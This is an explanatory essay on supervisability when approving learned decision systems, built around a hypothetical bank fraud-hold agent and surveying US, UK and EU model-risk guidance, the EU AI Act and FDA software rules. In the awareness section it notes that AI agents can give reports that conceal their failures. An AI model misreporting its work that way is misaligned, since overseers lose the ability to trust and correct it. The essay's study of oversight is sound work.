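# Supervisability as a criterion for approving learned decision systems

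## What supervisability means and what an approval decides

A learned decision system decides or acts by a rule that came from training on data or experience, not one written by hand. Before a bank, a hospital or a public agency puts one into use, an approval body usually has to permit it. This may be a regulator, a risk committee, a model-governance team or a senior official. The approval body can ask about the system's supervisability, which is the degree to which given people, with given tools and time, can notice its failures and stop or correct them before serious harm. The system's overseers are the people who watch it in use and may step in.

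Suppose a bank's filters hold 20,000 suspicious payments a day, and the bank wants a learned agent to rule on whether to release or block each one. The agent gets 1% of its rulings wrong, which makes 200 errors a day. An error loses $400 on average, so the daily loss is $80,000. The bank's risk committee has to decide whether this fraud-hold agent may go live. The loss may be acceptable if the people who do the job now lose more. The committee's harder problem is judging whether anyone at the bank would find out in time if the agent did much worse than 1% one day.

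### Why a learned system is harder to approve

A committee has much less trouble of this kind with a hand-written rule. Suppose the rule blocks every payment above $5,000 to an account less than a week old. Any member can read it and work out what it will do with any payment, now or next year. They can also object that it will block people from paying a deposit to a new landlord.

Nobody can read the fraud-hold agent in that way, so the bank knows its behaviour mainly from samples. Suppose the bank's validators, the staff who check independently that a model is sound and fit for its purpose, run the agent on 1,000 old payments and count 10 errors. The best estimate of the error rate is then 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or from roughly 100 to 370 errors a day. A bigger sample narrows the interval, but rare cases are harder to catch. A trick that fraudsters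 use in one held payment out of 5,000 will turn up about four times a day in service, yet a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of missing it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for the largest AI models. Their developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms, so evaluators mostly watch what the model does with selected inputs, and some failures appear only after deployment.

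A test result also becomes less reliable over time. Richard and colleagues note that changing populations and feedback loops already degrade ordinary machine learning after release, and that an agent with a memory can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same. The configuration record then shows no change, so nothing prompts a new test. A bank can remove that source of change by freezing its agent and giving it no memory, but it cannot stop fraudsters from changing their methods. According to the Leap Journal (2026), trust in the older scorecard, a fixed set of weighted factors, was based on inspecting how a bank built and used it, whereas banks now rent models that change continuously and that the banks themselves cannot fully inspect.

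### What the committee can decide

The committee must still decide whether to approve a system that tests well. Richard and colleagues separate testing, which produces data about a system's behaviour, from evaluation, in which someone judges the data against stated criteria. The next step is determination, in which an authority, typically outside the test organisation, decides whether to field the system and also weighs need, cost and schedule. The committee's vote is a determination of this kind.

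The committee has five possible verdicts. It can approve the agent as proposed. It can approve with conditions, for example that the agent never rules on payments above $10,000, or that two analysts are always on duty. It can approve a trial, say three months on one region's payments, after which the permission lapses unless the committee renews it. It can refuse. After any kind of approval, it can withdraw the permission.

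Supervisability matters to several of these decisions. A trial in which nobody can see the failures is just a small deployment, because the committee learns nothing from it. Withdrawing a system requires a fallback, meaning a process that takes over when the system stops. If the bank has dismissed everyone who used to rule on held payments, the committee can hardly use its power to withdraw the system. The decision to approve may also need to be revisited. For systems that change in service, Richard and colleagues call the determination a continuing act and want the evidence behind it to carry an expiry date.

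### The five conditions

Richard and colleagues, in the course of a review of military testing practice, set out what a person needs in order to supervise an AI agent. Five conditions come out of their account. For the bank they look like this:

- The overseers have a usable mental model of the agent. They know roughly what it is doing now, what it is likely to do next and where its competence ends, for instance that it is weak on payments to new business accounts.
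- They are aware of the situation, so that an odd run of releases catches their attention while it is still going on.
- They have the authority to intervene, without first having to persuade a manager who is at home asleep.
- They have time to act. The intervention window, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the point at which nobody can prevent its harm any longer, is longer than the time they need to notice, decide and stop the agent.
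- Their load is manageable. At 20,000 rulings a day the agent makes about 14 a minute around the clock, so one analyst cannot read them all and must have some way of knowing which to read.

That account is about military command and control and excludes classical machine learning, so applying its conditions to a bank is an extension. The extension seems safe, because the underlying research on awareness, time and load comes largely from studies of people supervising automated vehicles, ships and robots, and nothing in it depends on the system being a weapon or a language model.

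*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar list from theories of moral responsibility. It requires an overseer to have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control and fitting intentions. Much of this overlaps with the five conditions, but causal power is a stricter requirement than authority on paper. It excludes what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. The military account has no counterpart to fitting intentions. If the bank pays its analysts a bonus for every payment that goes through without delay, they may have the knowledge, authority and time to stop the agent and still let it run.

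The condition of awareness is also harder to meet than it appears. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is no meaningful control if that person receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change has happened, and it calls for an independent basis for judgment. Independence matters because agents can give reports that conceal their failures, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes. An analyst whose only source is the fraud-hold agent's own summary of its day therefore has less awareness than her screen suggests.

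### One agent, two teams

Suppose the bank has two branches, each with its own copy of the fraud-hold agent and the same stream of payments. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, fraudsters discover a kind of payment that the agent wrongly releases. From then on, the agent makes 50 extra errors an hour in each branch, which costs $20,000 an hour.

In the first branch, analysts work in shifts, see a live count of releases by type of recipient, and may suspend the agent on their own judgment. They notice the bulge and stop the agent after two hours, when the fault has cost $40,000. The second branch has one analyst, who works office hours and needs a manager's permission to stop anything. She sees the problem at nine on Monday morning and has permission by ten. By then the fault has run for 64 hours and cost $1.28 million.

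The two copies have the same accuracy, the same code and the same flaw. A committee that had studied only the agent could not have told the branches apart. This is why Richard and colleagues say that supervisability concerns "the operator-system pair rather than the system". An approval that names a model version but not the staffing is therefore incomplete. If the bank later cuts the first team to one person, it is running something the committee never approved, even though the agent is the same. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives a similar case from driving. Oversight of a self-driving car may assume that somebody inside could take the wheel, but that assumption fails once the owner uses the car to transport children.

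### Performance and interpretability are different questions

Performance is how well the system does its task before any human correction, by the measure the approval body has chosen. Suppose a rival agent gets only 0.5% of its rulings wrong and so saves the bank $40,000 a day. It sends released payments through a channel from which the bank cannot recall them, and its overseers get a weekly summary. On ordinary days the rival is plainly better. But if the Friday fault struck it and ran for a full week, the bank would lose $3.36 million, or twelve weeks of savings. The committee has to consider both the rival's higher performance and its lower supervisability.

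Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. Suppose the fraud-hold agent is a large neural network that nobody at the bank can interpret, but the bank delays every release by a day and asks the customer to confirm the payment. If customers answer, the analysts will learn of wrong releases while the money is still there, so they can supervise the agent without being able to interpret it.

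Manheim and Homewood do count understanding among the requirements of oversight, and they say that tools for explaining AI systems are often critical to it. But they mostly ask overseers to understand a system's inputs, outputs and components, and how it responds to change. One of their examples of a device that helps with this is a car's speedometer, which a driver can use without knowing how the engine works.

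### Control and oversight

Writers on this subject use "control", "oversight" and "supervision" loosely, often as synonyms. Manheim and Homewood try to separate them. In their scheme, control acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is either a review of what the system has done or a part of policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives to do better next time. They use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight.

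At the bank, a programmed limit that keeps the agent from releasing any payment above $10,000 is control, as is requiring an analyst to confirm certain payments before they leave. A monthly review of past rulings is oversight, as is a procedure for customers to appeal a block. The difference matters because oversight that finds an error afterwards protects the customer only if the bank can still undo it. Manheim and Homewood also use bank fraud as an example, noting that banks sometimes catch it in real time and sometimes catch it afterwards but early enough to reverse the transaction. When a bank can do neither, a later review may still prevent future fraud, but it can't undo the fraud that has already happened.

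The line between control and oversight is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system in real time and intervenes, as an analyst watching the live count of releases does. They concede that oversight which prevents harm needs a control to act through, and that the classification depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. For an approval, the label matters less than two demands they make of every arrangement. Someone must be able to detect the failures, and the firm must argue that its method suffices for the particular risk. Merely stating that there is a human in the loop does not show meaningful supervision. They also allow that some uses, such as a text game, may need no supervision, provided the developer says so and gives reasons.

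### Two levels of supervision

In finance, "supervise" already has another meaning. Under the effective supervision condition, one of the threshold conditions in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FCA must be capable of effectively supervising each firm it authorises. A parallel condition for firms under the Prudential Regulation Authority lists the relevant factors, including the complexity of the firm's products and how it organises its business. These conditions concern a regulator's ability to examine a firm, not whether an analyst inside the firm can catch a bad ruling.

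Both abilities matter for the fraud-hold agent, and a bank can have one without the other. The first branch's analysts might be excellent while the bank rents the agent from a vendor who shows the regulator nothing. Or the bank might keep immaculate records for its regulator but employ only one overworked analyst. Other people also have oversight roles between the analyst and the regulator. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs; systemic oversight, in which, for example, a developer watches for drift over many cases and retrains the model; and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer at the bank handles compliance oversight and supplies much of what a regulator will later see.

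Regulators face a similar difficulty. In an article on the website of the ACPR, the French financial supervisor, Beau (2025) says the ACPR's main issue with AI in finance is how to carry out effective and efficient oversight. *Supervisability* here means the overseers' ability to catch failures, except where the text expressly refers to the regulator's ability to examine the firm.

### Where the idea comes from

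The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues developed the idea of a person supervising an automatic process long before anyone applied it to learned systems. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied operators who directed semiautonomous underwater vehicles from a distance. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, trace the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer acts on new information by itself, with only blanket authorisation and occasional adjustment from the human, a description that fits the fraud-hold agent well.

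Sheridan and Hennessy divide the human's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. They also recognized that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. In their cycle the human learns, but the bank's agent also learned its rule through training and may learn a new one the same way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that Sheridan's framework suited physical systems with a clear ground truth, and so carries over only imperfectly to AI agents. A power plant operator can read the current pressure from a gauge, whereas the bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer complains weeks later.

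"Supervisability" has no settled legal definition, and the more common phrase "human oversight", which Article 14 of the EU AI Act uses, is not much better defined. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes meaningful human oversight to require monitoring in real time and overriding where necessary, most of which Manheim and Homewood would class as control. Sterz and colleagues also include the later reversal of faulty decisions. Gaube and colleagues offer a working definition but say that the concept lacks a common foundation. The lack of numerical criteria is a bigger problem for a committee than the lack of a definition. Richard and colleagues conclude that criteria for adequate awareness, intervention time and load do not yet exist for the agents they study. The bank's committee will have to write its own, such as how many minutes the analysts may take to notice a fault and how much money may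 leave the bank in the meantime.

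## How banks and their regulators approve learned systems

The committee has to write its own limits, but it can borrow a procedure from large banks. They already manage their statistical models, such as the ones that score loan applicants, through a routine called model risk management. They list each model, rate its risk, have someone other than the builder check it, and monitor it in use. The main US text on this routine is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly on 17 April 2026 by the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The regulators let each bank organise the work as it likes, so the route described here is plausible for the fraud-hold agent but not required by law.

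### From the inventory to the committee

The head of payments wants the agent, so she first enters it in the model inventory, the bank's list of the models it uses or is developing. Bulletin 2026-54, a later OCC framework for examining banks' use of AI, is a useful guide to what to record. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what the agent is and is not designed to do, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a human has to review or suspend it. The model-risk team, which keeps the inventory, can return an entry that lacks any of these details. "Reviews held payments" would fail because it doesn't specify whether the agent may release a payment or only recommend a release.

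The team then assigns a risk tier. Under the April guidance, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, which is how much of the bank's business relies on its output. The agent rules on 7.3 million payments a year, so its materiality is high and the bank should check it thoroughly. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and watch whether its use grows. The head of payments therefore has a reason to argue for a low tier, and the team must be able to overrule her. Materiality does not depend on who watches the agent, so the copies in the bank's two branches would get the same tier, although one branch needed two hours to stop the Friday fault and the other needed 64.

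Next the developers hand over their documentation and test results. The agencies mention out-of-sample tests, on data kept back from training, and out-of-time tests, on data from a later period. Out-of-time tests matter more for fraud because fraudsters change their methods. An agent trained on payments from January to June may do well on kept-back payments from May but badly on payments from September. The validators can send the file back if the developers ran only out-of-sample tests.

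The validators then check the model themselves. The agencies want them to provide "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who have the expertise to judge the model, are independent of its builders, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The validators assess whether the design is sound. For models whose theory is hard to examine, the agencies accept that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. The validators also compare the model's outputs with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis.

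Outcomes analysis of the fraud-hold agent is difficult. If the agent wrongly releases a payment, the customer will probably complain within weeks. If it blocks a payment, the money never leaves, so the bank does not find out whether the payment was fraudulent. A protest does not settle the question, because a fraudster may protest too. To estimate how many blocks are wrong, the validators need analysts to investigate a random sample of blocked payments by hand. Without that sample, the 1% error rate in the file is partly a guess, and the validators would have good grounds to refuse approval.

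The agencies give validators influence but no veto, so the bank's policy determines whether their refusal blocks the agent. Under the guidance, validators check the model's design, outcomes and continuing performance. They do not have to check whether an analyst could notice a fault and stop the agent in time, so even a favourable report may not cover this. A bank could validate the agent once, install it in both branches and still comply with the guidance.

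The risk committee needs evidence, which ordinary validation doesn't supply, of who will be on duty, what they will see on their screens, whether they may suspend the agent without permission, and who will decide on payments while it is off. The committee can refuse approval if any of these answers is poor, even if the agent's error rate is excellent. The head of payments should present the case but not vote on it, because their budget benefits from the agent. This conflict of interest is similar to the one the agencies warn about between people who develop models and people who validate them.

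The committee can also introduce the agent in stages. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, drew a comparison with electronic trading, where machines first supplied information to human traders, then worked beside them, and finally traded on their own, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). Hsu wanted banks to have controls and clear accountability in place before they moved to each new stage. In the first stage, the fraud-hold agent would only attach a score to each payment, and analysts would keep making the decisions. The bank would then learn how often the agent and the analysts disagree before any customer's money depended on the agent.

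Conditions work best when the committee attaches numbers to them. The Friday fault cost $20,000 an hour. If the committee will tolerate a loss of $60,000 from any one fault, the overseers have three hours from its start to stop it. Only the first branch meets that limit. But a fault four times as costly would reach $60,000 in 45 minutes, and the first branch would fail too. The committee therefore has to state how large a fault the condition covers, as well as how quickly the analysts must react.

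The agencies allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete, for instance because of an urgent need, if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and identifies suitable controls. The agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring its performance more closely. Closer monitoring is a safeguard only if failures become visible soon enough, so a bank should be slower to grant this exception to a system that is hard to supervise.

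After approval, the model's owner reports on its performance to the committee, which may ask for a new approval after a significant change. Internal audit usually checks that the process works rather than validating the model again. If the bank rents the model from a vendor, it may never see the code or the training data, but the agencies still expect the bank to validate the model and monitor its results. The committee can refuse a vendor that will not supply enough information for this.

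### The American guidance and the agents outside it

The April 2026 guidance replaced a better-known text that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted in 2017. That text, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the new one sets no interval. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, rescinds the OCC's version of SR 11-7, along with 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

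The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

The agencies' exclusions matter more for the fraud-hold agent. Their definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This includes a trained classifier that gives analysts a fraud probability, but not simple rule-based software such as the hand-written rule that blocks payments above $5,000 to new accounts. The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so an agent built on a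 large language model that reads the customer's file, queries other systems and releases the payment isn't covered. They don't define either term, so if the fraud-hold agent is an ordinary trained network that can release payments itself, lawyers could disagree about whether it is a non-agentic model or an agent.

Oddly, a bank therefore has the most detailed guidance for a classifier whose output a person still reads, and it may lose that guidance when it lets the system act alone. The agencies say that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything they have left out, and they announced a request for information on banks' use of AI. According to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has asked whether the existing guidance is fit for the future.

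American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for large language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labeled guidance. The piece predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its agents. That prediction was sound, as Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, though so far mostly to gather facts.

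### What examiners look for in an agent

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), an executive order made "super intelligence" the federal government's term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC wrote the framework for its own examiners and aimed it mainly at generative and agentic systems.

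The framework creates no new requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework has 16 components, including data governance, cybersecurity, testing and vendor risk, grouped under six headings that the OCC calls pillars. An examiner visiting the bank might use the components as follows.

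| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the fraud-hold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Can it release a payment of any size? |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | Can the bank recall a wrongly released payment? |
| Control | Safeguards against wrong or unauthorised actions | Which payments need an analyst's approval first? |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Who is on duty at 6 p.m. on a Friday? |
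| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Who rules on held payments while the agent is off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did the bank last try the stop button? |

The framework also sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4, the lowest, as covering uses that a human controls and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers uses that could affect customers or finances and that involve significant autonomy, and the OCC's example is real-time credit decisions. An article in the National Law Review lists those credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds among the higher-consequence uses likely to attract examiners' attention. The OCC attaches no fixed set of controls to any tier.

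These tiers differ from materiality because a bank may base them on how much agency it has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, as well as on the consequences of failure. Technical sophistication counts for less. The OCC observes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank that classified its agent this way could put the two branches in different tiers, because only one of them has someone watching at night.

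The OCC is fairly demanding of human reviewers. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* describes two arrangements. Either a human approves each action before the system carries it out ("human in the loop"), or the system acts by itself while a human watches and can step in ("human on the loop"). In either case, a reviewer may need the expertise to judge the action, information about it, the capacity to deal with it, and the authority to reject, change or halt it. These are close to the conditions that Richard and colleagues drew from military research, except that capacity here includes time and workload.

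The bank would most easily fail on analyst capacity. If it tried to satisfy the examiner by having five analysts approve all 20,000 rulings in an eight-hour day without breaks, they would have 7.2 seconds per payment. If a proper review takes three minutes, the bank would need 125 analysts. The OCC warns that high-volume approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to step in, can undermine oversight. Because people tend to approve what a machine proposes, requiring a click on every ruling could easily be a weaker control than having an analyst watch trends and investigate a few hundred suspicious cases, even though it would look stricter.

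An AI system can remain in good technical order while it does the wrong thing, so an alarm that sounds only when the software crashes would have missed the Friday fault all weekend. The framework mentions rate limits, kill switches and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when some measure passes a limit, as well as tested fallback processes. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validation at a single point in time may not suffice for systems whose behaviour changes with updates or prompts.

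The bank may still switch on the agent without the OCC's approval, so the bank's own committee is the last check before the agent affects customers' money. An examiner will judge the decision afterwards. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), teams of up to a dozen people carry out bank examinations over six to twelve weeks. In that time, the fraud-hold agent would make between 840,000 and 1.7 million rulings. An examiner can judge whether the bank's arrangements for catching bad rulings are credible and press the bank to improve them, but cannot catch the bad rulings directly.

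### Britain, the EU and the Financial Stability Board

British regulators define the field more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* (2023), took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. It covers models with qualitative output and does not exclude generative or agentic AI. The Authority also asks banks to consider applying parts of the process to important rule-based methods. The fraud-hold agent would therefore belong in the inventory regardless of its legal classification.

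SS1/23 is also more definite about who is responsible for the process. The board sets up the framework for managing model risk, and a named senior manager takes overall responsibility for it. The bank has to specify which committee or person may approve a model. It may consider how explainable a model is when rating its complexity, and it should consider restricting a model's use when it finds serious deficiencies. But the statement is mainly about whether models are sound, and a bank could satisfy much of it without measuring how fast an analyst reacts.

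The closest thing to a rule on supervisability in finance is the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm learned from data. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. Before deployment, the firm must set limits, including on order size and the number of trading venues. While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge and a risk-control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

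These duties concern the firm's people and equipment as much as its algorithm, and an outsider can check most of them, such as whether an alert arrives within five seconds. They do not cover payments, however, and a committee that copied them for the fraud-hold agent would have trouble with the alert. When a trading algorithm exceeds its position limit, the breach is visible immediately. A wrongly released payment gives no such sign at the time, so there may be no event to trigger the alert. The bank would have to choose a substitute trigger, such as a sudden rise in releases to one type of recipient. The kill function cancels waiting orders but not completed trades, and a version for payments would have the same limit.

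The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, published its final practices on AI in finance in October 2026. Two of the topics bear on the committee's vote: what should trigger human approval, and how to choose between a more explainable system and compensating controls. For the fraud-hold agent, the trigger might be a payment above $10,000 or a recipient the customer has never paid before. Choosing between explainability and controls is harder. The bank could replace its neural network with a scorecard that analysts can read, or keep the network and delay every release by a day while the customer confirms it. The delay may catch wrong releases better than the scorecard would, but it doesn't help a tenant whose deposit the agent wrongly blocks. With a readable scorecard, someone might have spotted that problem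 before launch. A compensating control should therefore address the specific failure that the lack of explanation hides.

### When regulators refused a whole class of models

Regulators once went further and refused a type of model altogether. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, had allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk. This is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. *Basel III: Finalising Post-Crisis Reforms* withdrew this permission in December 2017. When the Committee proposed the change in 2016, it said that the approach was too complex and that banks' modelling practices differed so widely that their results were hard to compare.

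Such models were hard to examine because each bank had to estimate an annual loss so large that it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exceeded in any year. Suppose two banks each have ten years of records, and both assume that annual losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for rare large losses, with a minimum of €10 million. The loss exceeded with probability p is then 10 × p^(−1/α) million euros, where a lower α means a heavier tail. The first bank estimates α at 2 and the second at 1.5. Their estimates of the median annual loss are close, at €14 million and €16 million, but their estimates of the one-in-a-thousand loss are €316 million and €1 billion. With ten observations, the standard error of an α of 2 is about 0.6, so the records aren't enough to determine which bank is right. Real models used many more loss events, but they still had to extrapolate far beyond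 them.

The replacement is a formula that any examiner can check. It applies fixed percentages to an indicator built mainly from the bank's income: 12% on the first €1 billion, 15% on the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% above that. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a starting capital requirement of €270 million. The standard then allows a multiplier based on the bank's average losses over ten years. If those losses average €18 million a year, the multiplier is 1. If the losses double, the multiplier rises to about 1.24 and the capital requirement to €335 million.

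A standard formula is less sensitive to risk, which is the obvious objection to it. It treats a well-run bank and a badly run one with the same income differently only if their past losses differ, and national regulators may remove even that distinction by fixing the multiplier at 1, as the EU and Britain have done. A bank that avoided a $1.28 million loss on a Friday fault by hiring night-shift analysts would then get no reduction, though it might have got one under a good internal model. I think the objection is correct as far as it goes, but it assumes that regulators could tell a good internal model from a convenient one, and they had come to doubt that they could.

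The decision has limits as a precedent for the fraud-hold agent. The Committee based it on what regulators could examine, not on what a bank's own overseers could catch. The decision applied only to capital calculations, so banks could still use the same models for their own planning. A standard formula was also available to replace the models, whereas a bank that refuses its agent may have only slow and expensive human review. In the same reforms, however, the Committee let banks keep many of their credit-risk models, but it set minimum values for some inputs and required a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which are used to calculate its capital requirement, to be at least 72.5% of what the standard methods would give.

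## How public rules make supervisability a condition of use

American bank regulators let a bank's committee decide how much supervisability should count. Other public bodies have taken part of that choice away from the people who want to use a system. The European Union requires makers of certain AI systems to design them for human oversight. US law exempts some medical software from regulation if clinicians can check its advice themselves. Canada's federal government bases the human role in a decision on how much harm the decision could do. Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions under a plan in which physicians check fewer of its decisions as it proves reliable.

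### The EU's duty to design for oversight

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help to decide on public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver the system in such a way that its overseers can:

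- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

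Suppose an employer uses a system that ranks 600 applicants for a job. The recruiter should know that it reads foreign qualifications badly and what a score of 72 means. She should be able to invite the applicant ranked 400th to an interview, and to stop the system if it starts to reject everyone from one town. A safe state would leave the remaining applications for a person to review, because rejecting them all by default when the system stopped would do more harm than the fault.

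These abilities cover much of what Richard and colleagues ask for, but Article 14 contains nothing explicit about time or workload. A recruiter who has all five abilities but only ten minutes for the whole list can't oversee much. Another article obliges the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A generous reading of "support" would include giving them enough time.

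The oversight measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If a recruiter reads every application anyway, a warning about the system's weak points may be enough. If the system sends rejections by itself, the employer may also need to review rejected applicants daily. The provider can build such measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

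For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider decides whether its own system complies. It checks its quality management, technical documentation and design process against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. An outside body must take part in assessing some biometric systems, as well as products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

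The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. The Act also requires the provider to define metrics in advance and test the system against them, and the tests must cover compliance with the oversight duty. Because the Act prescribes neither a measure nor a pass mark, a provider could time how long recruiters take to notice a planted fault, or it could check only that the stop button works.

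A provider may not lawfully sell a system that fails these requirements. National authorities can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the provider assesses its own system, though, no outsider will probably examine the oversight measures until people are already using the system.

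The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A major reason was the delay in the harmonised standards, the technical documents meant to turn the Act's general language into specifications. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and were still drafting when the Commission proposed the postponement that November. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the duties it covers. In practice, the standard on oversight will therefore determine whether Article 14 requires measured reaction times or whether most providers supply only a manual and a button.

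The fraud-hold agent would probably be exempt from all these duties. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. In December 2016 Congress excluded software for clinicians from that category if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information about a patient, or with material such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision and not replace it. The fourth criterion, which comes closest to supervisability, is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily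 on the recommendation itself.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads these criteria. It replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the earlier version without seeking public comment, and that its commissioner presented that version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

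One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. To meet the fourth criterion, the developer identifies the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and the practice guidelines behind its advice. The output shows how this patient's data match the guidelines and whether anything was missing from the record. A doctor can then disagree for a reason, for example because the software had no data on a recent operation. Even if the software is proprietary or hard to interpret, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of its method, data and validation studies.

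The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It doesn't intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as smoking history and blood pressure, but it will treat the same software as a device if it estimates the risk for the next 24 hours. The agency bases its reasoning on automation bias, which it expects to increase with urgency. A hurried clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

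The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software is one of the few public rules that make the time available to the overseer decisive. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved the point about time from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not explain which decisions count as time-critical. A developer whose software predicts deterioration over three days has to guess whether the term applies.

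The developer first judges for itself whether its product qualifies, without applying to anyone. If the FDA disagrees, the developer may have been selling an unauthorised device. The agency says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design permits an independent review. But under the statute, the exemption depends on what the software is intended to enable, regardless of how a hospital is staffed. The kidney software stays exempt whether a clinic gives doctors 20 minutes per patient or four.

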